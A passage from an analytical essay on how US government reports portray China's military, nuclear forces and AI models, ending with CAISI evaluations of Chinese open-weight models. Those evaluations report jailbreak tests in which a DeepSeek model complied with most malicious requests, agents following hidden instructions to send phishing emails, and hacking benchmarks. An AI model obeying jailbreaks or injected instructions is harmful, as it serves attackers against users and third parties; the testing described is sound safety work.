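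"Forces" is too strong a word, though. The Pentagon's published forecasts have not been worst cases, and the one in the 2020 edition was far too low. A Chinese figure would also help only if Washington believed it. If Beijing announced that it had 500 warheads, many in Congress would assume it was lying, and without inspections it couldn't prove otherwise. Beijing would then have gained very little by giving up its ambiguity. The figure would still be useful to outsiders, because a defector or a future inspector could expose it as false, which can't happen if Beijing never gives a number.

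### Whether the report has drawn anything out

In their replies to the Pentagon's report, Chinese officials neither cite it as a reason for releasing a figure nor give a new figure on the exact point the Pentagon got wrong. One or the other would be expected if the report had prompted China to disclose information. The only remaining evidence that it did is the suggestive timing of a handful of Chinese disclosures.

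The Chinese government's most substantial responses are its defense white papers. The one for 2000 appeared four months after the first edition of the Pentagon's report, and the State Council Information Office wrote in the foreword that it wanted to help the rest of the world understand China better. But Beijing had published its first defense white paper in 1998 and one on arms control in 1995, so the Pentagon's report can't have started the practice.

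The report may have influenced what China's later defense white papers covered. In 2013, for example, Beijing gave personnel numbers for the army's combat units, the navy and the air force. The Pentagon had wanted more openness about China's forces, but so had Japan and other neighbors. None of the ten defense white papers China published between 1998 and 2019 gave a warhead total.

Beijing came closest to giving a warhead total in 2004, when the foreign ministry stated in a fact sheet that China had the smallest arsenal of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain then had about 200 warheads, so the statement implied that China had no more than that. The Pentagon's report did not yet include a headline warhead estimate, and since it began giving one in 2020, Beijing has offered nothing as specific. By the Pentagon's count, China has since overtaken both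 Britain and France, so the 2004 claim would no longer be true.

In December 2025, Lin pointed reporters to a white paper on arms control that Beijing had published the month before, calling it a full overview of China's nuclear policy. It was China's first white paper on arms control in 20 years and, like the defense white papers, gave no warhead total. The 2025 edition of the Pentagon report can't have prompted the white paper, because it came out later. Earlier editions might have, but so might the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, due in the spring of 2026, where China would have to defend its record.

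Beijing refused to join the arms control talks with Russia that the Trump administration proposed, and it rebuffed the Biden administration's calls for a bilateral dialogue. In November 2021, less than two weeks after the Pentagon raised its projection of China's warheads in 2030 to at least 1,000, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met by video. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Sees Faster Chinese Nuclear Expansion* concluded that Beijing now seemed at least willing to consider talking. The projection may have made arms control more urgent for Washington, but the silo discoveries that summer had already done so. The two countries held a round of talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

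China's most useful disclosure to the United States was probably its warning before the missile test of 25 September 2024, when the PLA fired an ICBM with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. It was the PLA's first such test over the open ocean since 1980. The Pentagon welcomed the notice. The day after the test, Zhang Xiaogang said China's nuclear policy was "very stable, consistent and predictable", according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *China strictly follows nuclear policy of no first use of nuclear weapons* (2024).

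Beijing had good reasons, unrelated to the report, to give notice of the launch. An unannounced missile over the Pacific could look like an attack, and the warning revealed very little because American satellites would have detected the launch anyway. China also had some practice with such notices, since it agreed with Russia in 2009 that each would tell the other about ballistic missile launches.

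## Politics and selection in government reports on a rival

The Pentagon has reason to make China look strong, because a strong rival helps it get money from Congress. But the Pentagon also has reason to make China look manageable, because it runs the military talks with Beijing and works for presidents who sometimes want better relations. Outsiders can't watch the drafting, but they can compare editions published under different policies. They can also compare the series with the Pentagon's Cold War books on Soviet forces, since some of the claims in those books could later be checked.

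### The prefaces of 2023 and 2025

In the preface to the 2023 edition, the Department of Defense called China its "pacing challenge", meaning the rival against which it measures its own forces and plans. In the preface to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the department praised relations under President Trump, denied any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China", and called it "logical" that China's military power would keep growing as the country got richer.

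The change doesn't follow party lines. Officials had already called China the pacing challenge during Trump's first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'*. Each preface follows the White House strategy in force at the time. The 2023 preface cites Biden's 2022 National Security Strategy, and the 2025 preface cites Trump's, which had come out earlier that month. A preface is therefore good evidence about American policy but not about the PLA.

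The Pentagon complained in the 2023 preface that Beijing had "largely denied, cancelled, and ignored" routine military talks, but in the 2025 preface it promised a wider range of contacts with the PLA. The complaint moved to the third page of the first chapter in the 2025 edition, where the Pentagon suggests that China uses such talks to punish or reward the United States.

The 2025 preface also seems to be newer than the chapters behind it. It uses "Department of War", the name the administration adopted in September 2025, while the first chapter still uses "DoD". Officials may have added a friendlier preface to a largely finished text. That would explain what Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies called an "inherent contradiction" between China's military expansion and the claim of a stabilizing relationship, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon says China's nuclear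 warhead growth slows, commits to stabilizing tensions*. The two can be reconciled up to a point, contrary to Singleton's view, since governments can get along better while one of them keeps arming, as Washington and Moscow did for part of the 1970s.

### A report half as long

The 2025 edition has 100 pages, down from 182 in 2024 and 212 in 2023, and is the shortest since 2015, according to Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*. The contents lists of the 2023 and 2025 editions show where the cuts fell:

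| Chapter subject | Pages in 2023 | Pages in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 46 | 8 |
| Forces and capabilities | 70 | 24 |
| Operations near China | 32 | 21 |
| Global presence | 15 | no separate chapter |
| Spending and technology | 9 | 9 |
| Contacts with the PLA | 4 | part of the strategy chapter |
| Special topics | 8 | 6 |

The cuts were clearly uneven, although the chapters don't match perfectly. Strategy lost more than four-fifths of its pages, while spending and technology lost none. In the 2025 edition, the section on the security situation in the Taiwan Strait has about eight pages, the one on corruption in the PLA about five, and the one on nuclear capabilities only about three.

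A change of format explains much of this. On the day the report came out, Erickson (2025) noted in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon now concentrates on new developments instead of repeating background. The nuclear pages have nothing on China's ballistic missile submarines, very little on its nuclear bombers, and no analysis of several land-based missiles. Korda attributes the gaps to a lack of new information, not to changed assessments, and advises analysts to read several editions together. That is sensible advice for specialists, but a congressional aide who reads only the latest edition could easily conclude that the submarines don't matter much.

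The format explains less well why the 2025 edition has almost nothing on the size and makeup of the Chinese fleet, an omission Erickson found curious. The fleet is growing rapidly, and new ships are new developments. The Pentagon had given the same total of "over 370" ships two years in a row and perhaps had no new total to report, but it didn't tell readers that.

Schneider also complains that the Pentagon left out the DF-61, a large mobile ICBM that China first displayed at a parade in September 2025. Korda answers that the parade came too late for this edition. That is probably right, although the cutoff was not strict, since the Taiwan pages discuss Chinese military operations in 2025.

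The report's choice of material did not always make China look weaker or less threatening. Erickson considers the 2025 edition the most extensive public account of the PLA's recent purges and the clearest public account of Beijing's military goals for 2027. The pages on corruption could suggest a military weakened by corruption, but the Pentagon also judged that the PLA could come out of the purges more capable.

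The report also no longer gives a cutoff date, which the 2023 preface had set at the end of 2022. This change had no obvious connection to diplomacy.

### Whether the estimates followed the tone

If officials had softened the findings to suit the preface, most of the changes in the 2025 edition should make China look less dangerous. They don't:

| Subject | Change in the 2025 edition | Threat appears |
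|---|---|---|
| Warheads in 2024 | slower growth than before | smaller |
| Military spending in 2024 | top of the range cut by $73 billion | smaller |
| Warheads by 2030 | still over 1,000 | the same |
| New missile silos | first figure for loaded silos, more than 100 | larger |
| Aircraft carriers | nine by 2035, a new projection | larger |
| DF-27 missile | in service, with a conventional version that can reach the northwestern United States | larger |
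| War over Taiwan | China expects to be able to win one by the end of 2027 | larger |

The last row is the most informative. In the 2023 edition, the Department of Defense wrote that meeting the 2027 goal "could" make the PLA a more credible tool for unification with Taiwan. By 2025 it was writing, without that qualification, that China expects to be able to fight and win. An official who wanted to calm readers before Trump's planned trip to Beijing would surely have softened that sentence first.

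The mixed pattern is decent evidence against a general softening, but someone could still have softened a single figure, such as the warhead count, which gets the most attention. However, the oddest omission in the nuclear pages, the missing warhead number for 2035, dates from the 2023 edition, when the Pentagon was still calling China the pacing challenge.

The thaw praised in the preface could explain its softer tone but not the slower warhead production, because production slowed in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in The Philadelphia Inquirer that Beijing may feel less threatened than it did around 2021, and so feel less pressure to build warheads at full speed.

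### Different offices, different numbers

Other parts of the same government made far more alarming claims about China's nuclear forces. Trump told American generals on 30 September 2025 that China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a UN disarmament conference that China might reach parity "within the next four or five years". Schneider quotes both statements.

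The United States stockpiles about 3,700 warheads. China had 620 at the end of 2024 and would have to add about 500 a year to match that by early 2031. If Yeaw meant only parity with the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed, China would have to add about 150 a year, still more than twice the rate needed to reach the Pentagon's minimum for 2030. The two forecasts are technically compatible, because "over 1,000" has no upper limit. But Yeaw was speaking just after New START expired, when the administration wanted China included in any new agreement, and the prospect of China soon becoming a third superpower was a strong argument for including it.

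In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency published an assessment of missile threats to accompany Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. Schneider reports that the agency expected China's nuclear-capable hypersonic missiles to increase from 600 to 4,000 by 2035 and its land-attack cruise missiles from 1,000 to 5,000. (He also gives 700 ICBMs as the agency's figure for 2025, but the agency's chart projects 700 for 2035 and gives 400 as the current figure, the same as in the China report.) The Pentagon was willing to publish forecasts for 2035 in support of a missile shield, yet seven months later it published no warhead forecast for that year, a difference that matters even if every number in both documents is accurate.

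In their annual assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies wrote that China had no fixed timeline for unification and was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) described this as an apparent retreat from the Pentagon's warning, at a time when Trump was taking a more conciliatory line. But the two statements are compatible, because the Pentagon's summary highlighted what China expected to be *able* to do by the end of 2027, not what it planned to do. The public version of the assessment didn't explain the reasoning, so readers can't tell whether the agencies had new evidence or just a new emphasis.

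### The late first edition

Officials can also influence the debate by choosing when to publish. Taiwan Communiqué claimed, without giving a source, that the Clinton White House held up the first edition, which came out on 22 June 2000. The timing fits that claim fairly well. On 24 May the House had passed a bill giving China permanent normal trade relations, one of Clinton's main goals that year, and an official warning about Chinese missiles before the vote could have reduced support for it.

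The timing doesn't perfectly fit the idea that the White House delayed the report to protect the bill. The Senate didn't vote until September, so a White House determined to protect the bill would have waited longer. The report was also the first of its kind, and bureaucracies are often late with those. It came out the day after a House committee held a hearing on China's strategic intentions, a poor choice of date for avoiding attention.

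If the White House did hold the report back, the delay changed which votes the report could influence, but the White House doesn't seem to have removed the bad news. The Pentagon still wrote that a war over Taiwan involving the United States had become the main scenario in Chinese military planning, and that the balance of air power across the Strait could begin to shift toward China after 2005.

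The late release of the 2024 and 2025 editions is weak evidence of political interference. The 2025 edition came out later in the year than any other, and it too appeared during a trade truce. But the 2024 edition, published under Biden, came out only five days earlier in the year, and a long government shutdown had interrupted work in the autumn of 2025.

### Inflation and deflation

Some critics accuse the US government of threat inflation, which means systematically overstating a rival's strength, and others accuse it of threat deflation, which means systematically understating it. Chinese officials allege threat inflation nearly every year, and the budget motive they cite is real. The best-known recent critic to allege threat deflation is James Fanell, a retired Navy captain and former director of intelligence for the US Pacific Fleet.

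Fanell told Congress in June 2024 that American intelligence agencies had been "less likely to make the connections" about China because Washington was committed to engagement, the policy of trading and talking with Beijing in the hope that it would change. His examples in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024) are China's seizure of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and the seven artificial islands it began building the following year. He says the agencies were reluctant to call out the island-building until it was painfully obvious.

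He also blames Chinese deception and says that officers who gave warnings saw their careers suffer. In the House Oversight Committee transcript *Defending America from the Chinese Communist Party's Political Warfare Part II* (2024), he describes colleagues whose accuracy became a "career death sentence". He says the Navy fired him within months of a speech warning that China was preparing for a short war against Japan. Readers should probably consider both his firsthand knowledge and his personal grievance.

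Fanell's best example is the aircraft carrier. According to the Washington Times (2024), he testified that as late as 2006 US agencies judged that China did not intend to build one. China has since put three to sea. The agencies had a major clue, because the hull of an unfinished Soviet carrier, which later became China's first carrier, had been in the Chinese port of Dalian since 2002. But the error doesn't show why the analysts made it. They may have been afraid of offending Beijing, they may have thought the hull was just a curiosity, or Chinese leaders may not yet have decided whether to build a carrier.

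The China report's record fits neither charge well. Its worst published underestimate is the 2020 forecast that China's warheads would at least double in a decade. Engagement was over by then, and the Trump administration was blaming Beijing for the pandemic and pressing it to join nuclear talks with Russia. The administration had strong political reasons to publish a high number, but the forecast turned out to be far too low. In the early 2000s, when engagement was still policy, the Pentagon's estimates of Chinese military spending were probably too high.

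Asking who benefits doesn't help much, because people disagree about that too. Schneider argues that Beijing wants Americans to underestimate its nuclear forces so that they won't build more of their own. A month after the first edition appeared, Bates Gill, then at the Brookings Institution, told Congress almost the opposite in *Hearing on Chinese Military Power* (2000). He said that exaggeration gives China a psychological deterrent that its real forces could not provide, although he thought that dismissing its capabilities also helped Beijing. If overestimates and underestimates can each serve China, and can each serve some office in Washington, readers can infer almost nothing about an error's cause from its direction.

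Proving that someone deliberately distorted a figure usually takes internal documents. In 1967 the US military command in Saigon wanted to leave part-time militia out of its count of enemy forces in Vietnam, against the CIA's advice. General Creighton Abrams explained in a cable that a total of 420,000 or more, compared with the 299,000 already given to the press, would lead reporters to a gloomy conclusion. The cable, which became public years later, shows both the counting rule and a political motive for it. Neither Fanell nor Schneider offers comparable evidence about China.

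Congress can also partly check the public figures, because the armed services committees receive the classified version and could compare the two to find a number altered only for the public. Senator Tom Cotton, a prominent critic of Beijing who sits on one of those committees, complained in a 2025 book of the Pentagon's "consistent underestimates", but in the passage Schneider quotes he does not accuse anyone of publishing one number and giving Congress another. Comparing the versions wouldn't reveal a bias that affected both.

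Fanell's remedy is a "Team B" for China, named after a panel of outside experts that reviewed the CIA's Soviet estimates in 1976. The CIA had underestimated how many ICBMs Moscow would deploy in the late 1960s, so the panel had a legitimate complaint, but it overcorrected. According to Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), the panel suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had about 235. An outside panel can expose assumptions that insiders share, but if its members are chosen because they think the threat is understated, they will probably conclude that it is.

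### Soviet Military Power

The case for threat inflation is easier to examine in *Soviet Military Power*, a series of illustrated books that the Pentagon began publishing in September 1981. No law required the series, which ran to ten editions by 1991, the last under the title *Military Forces in Transition*. In the first edition, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger explained that NATO ministers had seen classified American briefings on Soviet forces and wanted the public in their countries to see as much of the material as possible. The Reagan administration was also asking Congress for a very large increase in military spending, and the books helped justify it.

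The Pentagon couldn't publish its secret satellite photographs, so it used paintings of many Soviet weapons and sites. But a painter can show a missile in flight or a laser firing even if no camera has recorded either. In the first edition, the Pentagon also laid the outline of a tank plant at Nizhny Tagil over a map of central Washington, where it covered much of the National Mall. The plant was enormous, but it was also one of the world's biggest makers of railway freight cars, so its size was a poor guide to how many tanks it produced.

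Gill warned of a similar habit in his testimony on China. He said analysts too often equate acquiring a weapon with being able to use it, because hardware is easier to see than training, maintenance and command. A book of accurate pictures and true statements can therefore still exaggerate a threat. Critics of *Soviet Military Power* also complained that the first edition had very little about American and NATO forces, which left readers unable to judge whether the Soviet totals were large.

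Moscow replied in early 1982 with an illustrated book of its own, *Whence the Threat to Peace*, and later updated it. It accused the Pentagon of distortion and devoted most of the book to American bases, missiles and plans. Moscow put much more work into this than a Chinese spokesperson puts into a reply, but it also left out detailed figures on its own forces that readers could compare with the Pentagon's.

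The American writer Tom Gervasi tried to fill that gap in 1988 by republishing the Pentagon's text alongside his own corrections, under the subtitle *The Pentagon's Propaganda Document, Annotated and Corrected*. He argued that the Pentagon had exaggerated Soviet strength and left out Western advantages. The format is good because readers can weigh each claim and objection together. But Gervasi had no access to Soviet bases or classified files, so he could show where the Pentagon contradicted other published sources, including its own, but couldn't establish which was right.

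### The lasers at Sary Shagan

Americans eventually got to look at the site behind one famous claim in the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power*. Several editions described a laser complex at Sary Shagan, a missile-defense test range in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Pentagon wrote that the complex might already be able to attack satellites and might later help to test missile defenses. A painting showed a bright beam rising from a domed building into the sky.

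In July 1989 Soviet officials let in a group organized by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, which included physicists and members of Congress. The visitors found fairly modest lasers. The physicists concluded that these were far too weak to be antisatellite weapons and better suited to tracking objects in space.

The Pentagon's story did have some basis in fact. Russian engineers later wrote that the complex, known as Terra-3, grew out of a 1960s project to destroy incoming warheads with lasers, and that the lasers never became powerful enough. American analysts had seen big buildings on a missile-defense range and guessed their original purpose more or less correctly, but they were wrong about what was inside. The text included some cautious wording, but most people would remember the painting, which showed a weapon firing, without any caveats.

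China's silos pose the same problem, although the Pentagon now thinks many of them contain missiles. Sary Shagan is therefore a reason to ask for evidence of what the silos contain, not to assume they are empty.

The wider Soviet record is mixed too. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, cites an internal CIA review from 1989, which found that every major estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Moscow would modernize its strategic forces. This supports the charge of inflation. But in 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked in 1986 at 45,000 warheads, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. A reader who discounted every official American figure in 1986 to allow for the Pentagon's interests would have had a more accurate view of the lasers but would have underestimated the warheads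 even further.

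## What the US government publishes about Chinese AI

US officials can download many of China's best AI models for free, whereas they can't count its warheads directly. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone with enough computing power can run and test these open-weight models.

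The Pentagon's China Military Power Report covers Chinese AI in only a few pages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, gives Chinese and American AI models the same tasks and publishes the scores.

### A gap without a measure

The Department of Defense wrote in the 2025 edition that Chinese progress on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models in 2024. It named no models or tests and didn't say how wide the gap was before or after. The statement would be true whether a twelve-month gap had shrunk to eleven months or to two. CAISI had published scores for three DeepSeek models by the time the edition came out, so the Pentagon could have cited a measurement, though a slightly later one.

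The Pentagon also listed military uses for language models, such as writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. These were mostly potential uses. In the most concrete case it reported, hackers linked to the Chinese state had used AI to scout networks, trick people into giving them access, and refine their commands.

A year earlier, the Pentagon was more interested in the use of AI to produce fake content. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes a passage from the 2024 edition in which the Pentagon wrote that Chinese military researchers had complained of too few staff with the language skills to produce convincing foreign content, and that generative AI might solve the problem.

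The 2025 edition is surprisingly sober about AI in Chinese weapons. Chinese arms makers advertised AI features at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, including a two-seat version of the J-20 fighter that would control drones flying alongside it. The Pentagon judged such features to be either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. Most of the unmanned systems still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. This assessment suggests that the Pentagon was not determined to inflate the threat. However, the executive summary mentions only that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI.

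Other official judgments are about China's aims. In their 2025 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies wrote that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" is a strong expression under the agencies' standards, but here it refers to whether the strategy exists, not whether it will succeed.

### Precise chip figures without sources

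The Pentagon was much more precise about hardware. It wrote that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. Huawei had stockpiled about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, another essential component. Huawei had also used shell companies to obtain about two million processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. (A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits.)

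In its AI pages, the Pentagon gave no source for these figures and did not qualify them with words such as "likely." In the same passage, however, it cited a DeepSeek paper for the company's claim to have made a cluster of older Nvidia chips more efficient. It also cited Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, for a plan by a group of Chinese companies to bring 70 percent of the semiconductor supply chain into China by 2028.

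Two of the unsourced figures closely match already public numbers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies for Huawei, citing government officials. The Pentagon may have confirmed both figures from classified sources or copied them. Agreement with Allen's figure proves very little, because that number came from officials. Kristensen and Korda's warning about an echo chamber in warhead estimates applies here too.

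The chip count is also less informative than it looks. The Pentagon wrote that the 50,000 chips were "of various types", and those types differ widely in computing power. Nvidia's H20, a weaker Hopper chip designed for the Chinese market, does about 15 percent as many calculations per second as the standard H100. If all 50,000 were H20s, they would have the raw computing power of about 7,500 H100s. DeepSeek wrote that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Hopper chips. That doesn't contradict the Pentagon's count, because a company can own far more chips than it uses for one training run.

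The Pentagon cited the two million dies as an example of Chinese companies evading export controls to get foreign AI chips, "including NVIDIA's latest generation of Blackwell". TSMC made the dies for Huawei's own Ascend processors, so they show that a Chinese company evaded the controls on a large scale, but not that anyone in China obtained Blackwell chips. The Pentagon gave no figure for Blackwell chips.

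### Five published tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Since September 2026, federal agencies have been under an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That is presumably why NIST now calls CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

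President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. It published at least five such tests in the following year:

| Published | Chinese models | Subjects | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | capability, cost, security, censorship | none stated |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | capability, censorship | none stated |
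| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | capability, cost | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | capability, security, safeguards | none stated, but about 6 months from the dates of comparable models |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | cyber only | none stated |

In the first test, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 standard sets of tasks, or benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

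In a table that CAISI published with its next test, DeepSeek V3.1 trailed American models by much more in some subjects than in others. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 solved 40 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent, which fits Lutnick's description. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0 percent and the best American model scored 90.2 percent.

CAISI sometimes described results more harshly than its numbers warranted. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, the other cyber test, it scored 50.5 percent to V3.1's 36.7. It also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, by 93.1 percent to 91.8.

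The biggest differences in the first test were in security. CAISI tried jailbreaking the models, or wording forbidden requests so that a model answers them anyway. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work, for example by sending phishing emails.

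CAISI also measured how often the models repeat the Communist Party's positions. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so a model can look more or less censored depending on the language of the test.

### How a score becomes a lag in months

A lag in months is easier to understand than a list of scores, but it takes more assumptions. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to grade students and exam questions together. The method gives every model a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

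p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. CAISI found the capability and difficulty values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the capabilities on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance.

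CAISI estimated the lag by finding when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. GPT-5 had done so about eight months earlier. If the best American score rose by 460 points in those eight months, or about 57 a month, the stated statistical error of 28 points for V4 Pro equals only about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests matters much more, as these results from the same evaluation show:

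| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | none |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 55% |

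According to DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released only two months earlier, a much shorter lag than CAISI estimated. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them, while DeepSeek chose which results to report.

One explanation for the pattern in the table is contamination, where a model has seen a test's questions or close copies during training. CAISI kept PortBench private to prevent this, and it used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few people have seen. But V4 Pro's largest shortfall was on the hacking challenges, which are public, so contamination can't fully explain the pattern. The mathematics tests had also become too easy to separate the best models, which would hide a gap even without contamination.

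CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, so a single hacking benchmark counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking benchmark from only part of the tasks. Different weights could easily have changed the lag by a few months, and outsiders can't fully recalculate the lag because they don't have PortBench.

Some outside estimates are similar. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, estimated that the Chinese lag had averaged seven months since 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated a lag of three to twelve months in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

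Estimates in percent look far smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which tests they are based on. In the same month, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were 6 percent apart on the science questions and 44 percent apart on rewriting programs.

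### When the tests change

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests that the gap had narrowed by the summer. CAISI found the model, released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That is a lag of about six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro.

But GLM-5.2 scored hardly better than V4 Pro on the eight benchmarks they shared. It led by more than about two points only on the hacking challenges, where it scored 39 percent to V4 Pro's 32, and it was slightly behind on PortBench, though within the margin of error. CAISI had meanwhile dropped the abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro had trailed badly, and added a new cyber test. The change of tests may therefore explain at least some of the two months, much as the Pentagon's forecasts for the Chinese fleet fell when 22 corvettes moved to the coast guard. CAISI could settle this by recalculating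 V4 Pro's lag with the new tests.

Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly, as the cyber results show. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag in cyber was only about four months. But American models had improved so fast in those months that the difference in ability was still large. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

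CAISI took care to test the Chinese model fairly. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up the model correctly. On the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

The comparison of safeguards is less even. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on, but ran the Chinese models from the bare weights on its own servers. The filters may therefore explain some of the difference in refusals, and CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. The setup is still realistic for deliberate misuse of an open-weight model, since the person misusing it would also run it without filters.

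CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covers only cyber skills. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

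Other rankings from the same month made K3 look much closer to the frontier. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 outranked the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This is compatible with the government's result, because a model can write answers that people like and still be mediocre at hacking. Readers needed both results to avoid underrating K3 as a product or overrating it as a weapon.

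UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and noted that K3's place on their chart of cyber capability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. They also gave GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark as 24 percent, although it had been 21.4 percent in CAISI's report earlier that month, with a stated error of 0.9. They didn't explain the difference on the page.

### Who gains from the result

A strong China helps the Pentagon's budget, but the Commerce Department promotes American products and has more to gain if Chinese models look weak or unsafe. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek test as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", a claim that also promotes American companies. CAISI is the industry's main contact in the government, and NIST lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among CAISI's tasks.

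CAISI's published results don't consistently favor the American side, as they would if it only wanted to talk down Chinese AI. In September 2025, it found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, it was reporting that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it said GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at its release. It also found that none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on the model.

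Officials can also withhold all of a test's results. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security, an online journal on national security, that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. This is one person's account, but that person was there, and the first published scores for R1 did appear only that September. By March 2026 CAISI was promising faster evaluations, and a presentation by NIST (2026) listed "rapid-fire evaluation" of Chinese models among its activities.

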